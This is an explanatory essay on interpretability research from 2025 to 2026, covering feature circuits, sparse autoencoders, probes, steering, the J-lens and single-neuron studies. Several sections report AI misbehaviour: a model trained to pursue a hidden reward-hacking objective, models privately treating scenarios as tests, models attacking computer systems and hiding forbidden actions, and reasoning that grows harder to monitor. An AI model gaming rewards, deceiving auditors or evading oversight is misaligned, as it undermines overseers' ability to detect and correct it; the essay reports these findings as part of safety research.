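In October 2025, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar described in *Circuits Updates* a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to the eyes of an ASCII face, to the circles that serve as eyes in SVG code and to written descriptions of eyes in several languages. They removed all comments from the code so that no label identified the eyes. Other features respond to mouths and ears, or to whole dogs and cats. When they gave a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an SVG drawing of a dog, they found features for many body parts.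 That model's eye, nose and mouth features also responded to the ASCII face.

An "@" activates the eye feature only when it comes after enough of the drawing to suggest a face, such as the top two lines of an ASCII head. In SVG, one circle for the outline of the face is enough. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the text, keeping the same elements, the activation disappeared. A person looking at the finished SVG drawing would hardly notice the new order, but a language model processes text from beginning to end and can't use what comes later.

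Order affected other parts too. In a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code, and it activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes. When they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes in another drawing, the mouth feature responded most to the dog's red collar. The dog's ears and nose also weakly activated the eye feature. These mistakes suggest that the features are less specific than their names and respond to something like "a shape that could be an eye here".

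Adding or removing features changed what the model drew. Suppressing a "smile" feature turned a smiling face into a frowning one, and partial suppression produced a straight mouth. Adding a "cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

These results match the first part of the dog comparison surprisingly well, and the dependence on context is what one would expect if a face helps to identify its parts. But Tarng and colleagues presented the work as preliminary and hadn't yet investigated how the features become active. Nobody had traced the weights from eye and ear features to a dog feature. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) have since extended attribution graphs to models that take in actual images, and report circuits that combine visual features with concepts from language.

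### Counting characters along a curve

Some quantities don't divide neatly into parts. When a document has lines of limited width, a model has to predict where each line will end, although its input contains neither character counts nor a visible margin. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including its space and full stop, so Claude predicts a line break.

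The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to the neurons in *Curve Detectors*, which respond in turn as a curve rotates. In both cases, a few overlapping detectors cover a continuous quantity. Unlike orientations, which form a closed circle, a character count has a beginning and can keep growing.

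A second description uses a curve instead of separate features. The researchers averaged Claude's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of the variation in six dimensions. The ten features mark positions along this curve, and counts in between activate two or three of them at once. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count, Claude changed its prediction about the line break.

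A curve makes it easy to compare two numbers. Suppose each character corresponds to 6 degrees on a circle, for both the line width and the current count. An attention head can rotate one circle relative to the other, so that its score is

score = cos(6° × (line width − count − 5))

For a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 45, 0.5 at 35 and 0 at 30, so the head responds most strongly when about five characters remain. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the margin. A plain circle isn't enough either, because counts 60 apart would land on the same point, so extra dimensions are needed to separate them. The real heads also align the two curves with an offset, and several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the space left.

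The team used this explanation to look for a textual equivalent of an optical illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. Inserting "@@" in ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, shifted the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

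InceptionV1's curve detectors and a language model seem to represent two very different quantities in much the same shape, a rippled curve. Packing many values into a few dimensions makes the curve ripple, so that values some distance apart are represented by partly opposite directions and values further apart by similar directions again. Olah had predicted such ripples for the curve detectors, and Gorton found them in the features from *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

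Curved representations complicate the search for a fixed list of features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* points out that no single sparse-autoencoder feature covers a whole curve, though a group can reconstruct it. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress towards discovering their curve until they used such features. The features alone would have given them a correct but needlessly complicated explanation, split into many pieces that belong together. They found a simpler one because they knew what quantity to measure, whereas concepts such as "eye" or "justice" have no obvious quantity to measure.

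### Circuits small enough to read whole

Another option is to train a model whose wiring is simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, which left each neuron with few connections and made it harder for the model to spread a concept across several neurons.

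They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they froze as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, to locate the mark, and the second's as its value, to carry the kind of mark to the end of the text. Unlike the graphs from Claude, this circuit explains why the attention head reads where it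 does. The researchers could also test it more directly than Karpathy's team had tested the quote cell in 2015. The model still performed the task when they froze nearly everything outside the circuit, and it performed far worse when they removed the circuit's nodes.

A circuit in the model determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

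These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. They explained three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several units. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. However, they also trained some sparse models to mirror an ordinary model layer by layer. Changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's prediction as expected.

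*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but the same wasn't true of ordinary models. Language models can therefore have weights that a person can read like instructions, as in the dog-head circuit, at least when researchers train them to.

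### Fixed weights and single prompts

The quotation circuit and InceptionV1's curve circuit are explanations of weights, which are the same for every input. *Curve Circuits* could therefore rebuild its circuit by hand and test it on any drawing. An attribution graph applies to only one prompt, because its connections depend on which features are active and where the attention heads attend. Its error nodes also change from prompt to prompt. The Dallas graph has no California features, so finding the features for the swap required a second graph, for Oakland.

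Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the transcoder's fixed weights without reference to a prompt, but interference made this difficult. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice. Many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games had no clear relation to games. Accounting for how often two features are active together gave a more sensible list, but it can hide inhibition, because a feature that always switches another off is never active alongside it. The left-facing and right-facing units in the dog-head circuit inhibit each other this way, so the same filter could remove their mutual inhibition, one of the most important parts of that circuit.

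The weights were easier to read for sums of two numbers below 100, where researchers can test all 10,000 possible inputs. In these sums, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both contribute to a feature for answers ending in 5. Claude needs this middle step because a feature's total input is a weighted sum. Without this step, a feature's totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature active for the first two sums would then also be active for at least one of the others, so it couldn't detect only sums that equal 5.

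Outside such narrow tasks, the graphs vary even between nearly identical questions. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Twenty of them were active for all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three simplified graphs.

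## Whether named features explain and change behaviour, 2025 to 2026

Researchers used the floppy-ear detector to help explain the label "Labrador retriever", and features in language models can help explain outputs in a similar way. Swapping Texas features for California ones changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, and strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature made it bring up the bridge in its answers. But the researchers had picked features that worked, and they didn't check whether a simpler method would have done as well. In 2025 several teams compared features with simpler methods on practical tasks.

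### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the first half of that year taught him little. The team was improving its reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores made the method more useful.

It then chose a practical test, which was to tell from a chat model's activations whether a user wants help with something harmful. The model was Gemma 2 9B, whose weights Google has published. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025; SAE stands for sparse autoencoder).

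The usual method for detecting harmful prompts is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. Training on labelled examples sets the weights so that the sum is positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. The team compared this with probes of the same form limited to one autoencoder feature or to at most 50.

They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that can use thousands of numbers may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, whereas one restricted to a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to do so.

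The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also included harmful text with a harmless task attached, such as counting the words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A harmful request still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak succeeded.

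The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature separated the training examples well. About 20 features together did, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

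Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the features did badly. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe was combining many other concepts. Or the concept may exist, but the autoencoder failed to find it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result on many more datasets, including difficult ones with little data or wrong labels. Features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to the other available methods did not consistently improve results.

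A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the test used people's definition of harmful intent. Gemma's concept might be slightly different, and a feature that captured it exactly would then score worse than a probe fitted to people's labels. The reader suggested testing whether features predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse. That would be closer to the floppy-ear case, in which features are used to explain an answer, than DeepMind's test of how well features classify prompts.

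### What a probe can't look for

A probe learns whatever separates two sets of examples. To train one, researchers have to collect examples with and without a property, so they can only probe for properties they have already thought of. An autoencoder needs no labels, so its features may include one that no researcher would have thought to look for.

The DeepMind team came across such a feature while preparing its data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, and the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe trained on this data might have learned, with made-up numbers,

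score = 3 × danger − 2 × question − 0.5

The request "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house" might have a danger value of 0.8 and a question value of 0, which gives a score of 1.9, so the probe would classify it as harmful. If the same request were phrased as a question, the score would drop to −0.1. The probe would then classify it as harmless, and nothing in its training data would correct the error.

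The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the published results slightly understate what the features contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading a trained probe's dataset examples from a large collection of ordinary text, which doesn't require an autoencoder.

### Making a model write about something

Steering is the other obvious use for a named feature. The usual way is to add the feature's direction d to the activations x at some strength α:

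new x = x + αd

The text doesn't change if α is too low and becomes incoherent if it is too high. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared this method with other ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. Some of the other methods learned from examples in which a language model answered an instruction, either normally or with the concept included. The simplest alternative was a prompt that asked for the concept.

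Each answer was rated from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 3/(½ + 1 + 1), or 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. For example, a model that responds to a request for a pancake recipe by saying it is the Golden Gate Bridge gets 2 for the concept but scores 0 overall because it ignored the instruction.

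Prompting did best, and features did much worse than both prompting and methods that learn from examples. This doesn't show that the features have no effect, because prompting is a very strong baseline for chat models, which developers train to follow instructions. InceptionV1 has no equivalent of prompting because it doesn't take instructions.

Some of the poor result came from choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name features, and scored close to LoRA, a common method that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights. But this selection method requires specifying the concept and collecting examples first, just as training a probe does.

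### Real, complete, or best for the job

Results like these bear on whether the features are real, whether the list of them is complete, and whether they are the best tool for a particular task. These are separate questions, so the results are not necessarily evidence against features in general.

A feature counts as real here if the model uses it. The evidence for this is that changing a feature changes the model's answer in the way the feature's name predicts, as in the Texas and California example. This evidence holds even if a probe detects harmful intent better than any feature does.

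Completeness is much harder to establish for a real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs it tested found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The method may work better on real activations, but a fairly good reconstruction can evidently miss most of the features.

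Whether features are the best tool depends on the task and the alternatives. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in an exchange with Nanda that even a perfect and complete list of features might not beat an ordinary probe, so the DeepMind result was weak evidence about the quality of sparse autoencoders. Nanda thought that a clear, complete list should have done better. A small gap wouldn't have worried him, but he took a large one as a sign that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts. He added that his doubts also rested on failures on other tasks and the known faults of the autoencoders.

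Marks seems right about the logic. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, and training picks the one that best fits the labels, so the probe has an inherent advantage over any list of features. But the gap does count against the hope that each of a model's important concepts would correspond cleanly to a single feature on the list.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Features should be better suited to looking for something that nobody has labelled. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, describes such a search. Chat models often learn from a reward model, a second program that scores their answers during training. The researchers taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model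 also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was apparently to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

Four teams then examined the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoder features as well as other techniques, such as searching the training data and trying to draw the objective out of the model. The fourth team did not find it. That team could only talk to the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

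This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate what the features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds documents with similar meanings, was a good baseline in the same exercise. He took this to mean that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. One model and four teams are also a very small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced 56 models with various hidden behaviours, so researchers can compare auditing tools on more than one case.

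A later method uses written descriptions instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark, and could succeed without the training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so.

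Training rewards these descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By March 2025 the DeepMind team had decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a broader change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific problems in making advanced AI safe.

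Several of the reasons had appeared in the March post. The team doubted that a model contains one true set of concepts, and didn't expect better autoencoders to fix all the known faults. Independent projects on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models had also produced negative results, and most of the successes were in narrow or artificial settings. The team argued that if the method were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where it beats other methods. They also thought that many goals don't require a complete account of a model, and that a decent approximation might be enough to find out whether it is deceiving people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

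Under the new approach, researchers choose a proxy task, an objectively measurable problem that stands in for the one they care about. They try prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning first, and design something more complicated only if those fail. Curiosity-driven projects are still welcome, but they have a time limit and end with a proxy task to check the result.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues against judging interpretability research by whether it outperforms methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers now have to beat those methods on the same measure, even though looking inside a model adds overhead that the other methods avoid. Work therefore survives if it scores well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post considers natural language autoencoders a bad compromise because nobody can trace which part of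 an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving results on the measure.

Olah's team spent months studying ten curve detectors. The work improved no classifier and would probably have failed a proxy task, but it produced some of the best evidence that people can read a network's weights. DeepMind's linear probe, by contrast, detects harmful intent almost perfectly but reveals almost nothing about how Gemma recognises it.

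Marks's more practical objection is that some properties are very hard to label. Suppose we want to know whether a model outputs the answer it computes to be correct or the answer it predicts the user will believe. The reply is the same when the two answers agree, and when they differ and the user is wrong, a person labelling the replies may make the same mistake as the user. A probe can't be trained without labels, but interpretability might still distinguish the two processes inside the model. Marks thinks most of the field's value lies in cases like this, and only about 35 per cent in discovering problems that nobody anticipated.

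His own demonstration used a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and partly relies on their gender. He and his colleagues reduced this reliance by removing features that looked related to gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

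### Anthropic's J-space

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces one direction for every token in the vocabulary, at every layer:

1. Choose a position in a text, and calculate how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at that position and at every later one.
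2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply J by the weights that the model uses to turn its final layer into token scores. Each row of the result is the direction for one token.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's normal last step and list the tokens with the highest scores. The 2018 displays used the same kind of gradient, computed for a single photo, to estimate how much an ear adds to the score for "Labrador retriever". J is averaged over many texts, which shrinks effects that depend on one context. In a made-up example, the effect of a direction that raises the score for "dog" by 2 in one text out of 1,000, and does nothing in the others, averages 0.002, while the effect of one that raises it by 0.5 in every text averages 0.5.

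The J-space consists of all the activations that a small number of these token directions can produce when added together with positive weights. It is therefore coarser than a single feature, although each direction is about as specific as one. The limit on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary. The paper reports that most of a model's features lie outside the J-space.

Each J-lens direction has a token as its name from the start, so researchers don't have to work out a name afterwards or label examples as they would for a probe. But a concept needs a one-token name to get its own direction. "Floppy ear" would not get one, though the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. The readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

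The J-space affects behaviour. When it was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings when the model hadn't mentioned that it might be in a test, and removing those directions sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had been absent before. The readings included "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" for one trained to exploit the preferences of reward models. The last two words would have been a useful clue for the teams in the auditing exercise.

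These words appear without anyone asking for them, and experiments that removed them have shown that some matter. But a list of words explains much less than the dog-head circuit does. The word "trick" doesn't show who is tricking whom, or what made the word appear. The readings can also be wrong, because a few positions add a lot of noise to the average. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

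### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed direction. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That aim is close to the first two claims in the dog comparison, extended to a whole language model. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

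DeepMind's reasons had a lot to do with disappointing results, while Lindsey begins with the urgent need for the work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this behaviour. The team has recently put a good deal of effort into these investigations. It also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect later models.

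Lindsey's other main concern is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This affects the argument over DeepMind's approach, because reading the written reasoning is one of the simple methods that researchers are supposed to try first. If models stop writing down most of their reasoning, a tool that added little before could become necessary.

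The team still pursues the older aim in a reduced form. Alongside monitoring and investigations, it will continue basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, now at several levels of abstraction. The J-space fits this approach because it represents a model's reasoning as a changing set of words, without first identifying every component that produces them.

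## A return to single neurons, 2026

The J-space summarises a model's reasoning without separating its parts. In October 2026, three months after Anthropic published it, Cammarata proposed studying single neurons again. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on single neurons because they misread a few famous examples, and that they can study a model without first training a second network to untangle it. He calls this a working hypothesis.

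Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire gains if people believe networks are easy to understand, so outside checks matter more than usual.

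### The cat-and-car neuron again

In 2020, Olah's team thought that neuron 4e:55 responded to cats and cars because the network had put two unrelated features in one neuron. Cammarata now says that it detects V shapes. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) gives examples in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*: a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Balls, wheels and round faces inhibit it.

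On this account, the old optimised pictures misled people because ImageNet has so many photos of animals. An optimiser that only has to raise the activation adds whiskers and fur, which makes the neuron look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team adjusted the settings to keep the optimisation close to the way real photos activate the neuron. They also looked at what lowers the neuron's total most.

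Looking at both ends of the neuron's range helps, because a neuron that wheels suppress is unlikely to be a car detector. However, InceptionV1's ReLU turns all negative totals into zero, so later layers get no information about how round something was. "V shape" is a hypothesis that needs testing, as "cat or car" was. *Zoom In* had considered a common shape but seen none in the pictures, and the new name also has to cover cat legs. The tests used on the curve detectors would work here too. If the hypothesis is right, bare Vs of many sizes should activate the neuron, and a cat's face with a rounded outline should not.

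The other example was the car feature that spreads over dog neurons in the next layer. Superposition makes a clear prediction here. If the network is storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, something later on has to read that combination. For example, suppose a car activates three dog neurons, A, B and C, at strength 1 each, and no dog ever activates more than two of them. A later neuron could then detect cars by computing

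max(0, A + B + C − 2)

which gives 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network reads the combination. According to 高, his team had AI agents trace the circuit and cut its connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether something faces the camera squarely, with matching left and right sides. A car seen from the front has this property and so does a dog in a portrait. The signal later divides between the circuits for cars and those for dogs.

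This correction is more convincing than the V shape because it concerns what later neurons do as well as what a picture looks like. It removes the example that introduced superposition, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. But neurons can respond to several features without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer stores no more features than it has neurons. A cat-and-car neuron was therefore never proof of superposition, and explaining one without superposition doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

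### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization to explain why so many neurons respond to odd collections of things. In this process, a neuron starts by responding to one thing, extends to something related, and then extends again from there. One neuron in a language model started as a detector for "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. In an illustration of the idea, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron responded to unrelated things.

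Under superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so we learn very little about two features from their sharing a neuron. Recursive generalization instead predicts that the two features are connected by a series of small steps, which should appear one after another during training. Cammarata has watched neurons develop in this way. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, which seemed to be generalizing too broadly, but to related features.

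It matters that he watched them grow, because people can connect almost anything after the fact. In the BERT study of 2021, annotators sometimes found patterns in sentences picked at random, even though they were looking for a single pattern rather than a chain of associations. A good test would be to mix real neurons with fake ones assembled from unrelated examples, and have people look for a chain in each without knowing which were real.

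Someone who uses the "iy" neuron to monitor a model has to know that it also responds to "do it yourself", even if there is a clear and sensible explanation for that response. Cammarata claims that researchers can find this out by studying the neuron itself.

### InceptionV1 with a better design

The last layer of InceptionV1 had looked the hardest to understand. According to 高, researchers thought people could understand about 5 per cent of its neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture for making the later layers "overflow", and weak tools for making them look even more muddled than they were.

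To test this, Cammarata trained a version with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Designers had introduced the changes to help deep layers learn, and easier interpretation was a side effect. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are "easily interpretable", and he has put the network online for anyone to browse. He names ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, as an example of a modern architecture with such a last layer. Unlike InceptionV1, ConvNeXt has a residual path that lets signals bypass each block.

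Since the size stayed the same, a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason for the original confusion. But the last layer of a classifier is a favourable place to look, because only a single weighted sum separates it from the class scores, and training pushes its neurons towards distinctions that match ImageNet's labels and that people already have words for.

"Easily interpretable" is also a judgement, and tests with human participants haven't shown the same improvement. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found newer networks no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Their participants worked from real photos as well as optimised pictures, so poor optimised pictures can't be the only explanation for the result. Both results could be right if modern designs improve interpretability mostly in the last layer. Running the same test on Cammarata's network would show whether other people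 find its neurons as clear as he does.

### Ten neurons instead of 480

Cammarata trained the improved network at sizes that differ by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at each size. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for particular kinds. He takes this as evidence that a network with too few neurons represents coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones in the same neuron.

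高 describes a more extreme version of this experiment. The layer mixed3b normally has 480 channels, including the ten curve detectors, and InceptionV1 has no residual path around it. Cammarata cut the layer to ten channels and trained the network from scratch. All ten channels were readable. One detected curves at every angle, replacing the separate curve detectors, and two others responded to various kinds of circles.

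*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect something different. It assumes that only a few of the underlying variables are present in any one input and that activations can't be negative. Under these assumptions, the best code gives each variable its own neuron if there are enough neurons, but otherwise spreads the variables over many neurons, as superposition predicts. The result therefore supports Cammarata only when there are enough neurons.

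One way to reconcile them is to compare what each network is trained to do. The toy networks of 2022 had to recover every feature, so losing one increased their error. An image classifier only has to get the label right. If the label "Labrador retriever" hardly depends on the exact angle of a curve, ten curve detectors can merge into one with little loss of accuracy. A language model has much less room to merge features, because one that merged Dallas with Oakland would name the wrong state capital. The experiment is therefore good evidence about classifiers but rather weak evidence about language models.

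高 also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the network's own neurons. If this holds generally, it would be a weakness in a method meant to separate meanings. Gorton's autoencoders, however, split one InceptionV1 neuron into narrower features for two different angles.

### A neuron with a gate

The neurons in most current language models differ from those in InceptionV1. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called gate and up, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth function:

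activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to −0.28 at the lowest. The table shows the four combinations of signs:

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | 3.93 | −7.86 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
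| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

An open gate allows a large activation, and the sign of up determines whether the neuron adds its fixed pattern to the residual stream or subtracts it. Shone and Dunlap found that the gate of the "John" neuron in Llama was open only for negative activations, so the neuron produces "John" by subtracting its pattern.

The two ends of a neuron's range, called its poles, can have different functions. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines all four combinations of signs separately, because some neurons behave quite differently in each. A tool that shows only the texts with the highest activations misses most of this behavior, which may be partly why neurons in modern models looked so confusing.

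In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

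Counting poles makes the neurons look more specialised than counting whole neurons would. A neuron with a different function at each pole adds two single-function poles to the total, even though the neuron itself has two functions. Counting this way is reasonable if the model uses the poles as separate signals, which the gate's arithmetic allows. But the 90 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the older figures for whole neurons.

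### How many neurons a token needs

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence from another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers kept only the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss was 2, that is an increase of 0.058, which raises perplexity by about 6 per cent.

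Most of a neuron's influence came from extreme activations, either positive ones above the 97th percentile or negative ones below the 3rd. This suggests that researchers can focus on a neuron's strong responses, which are also the easiest to describe.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the result holds beyond one model. The post tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the share of neurons falls as models grow, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still goes up:

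| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's experiment also left untouched one expert that every token passes through. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent. Keeping the strongest 12 per cent would have been enough if they had been selected from all active neurons.

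inneratom-ai raises another doubt about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it, and if those are all about geography, the neuron will look like a geography specialist. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The check has not been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

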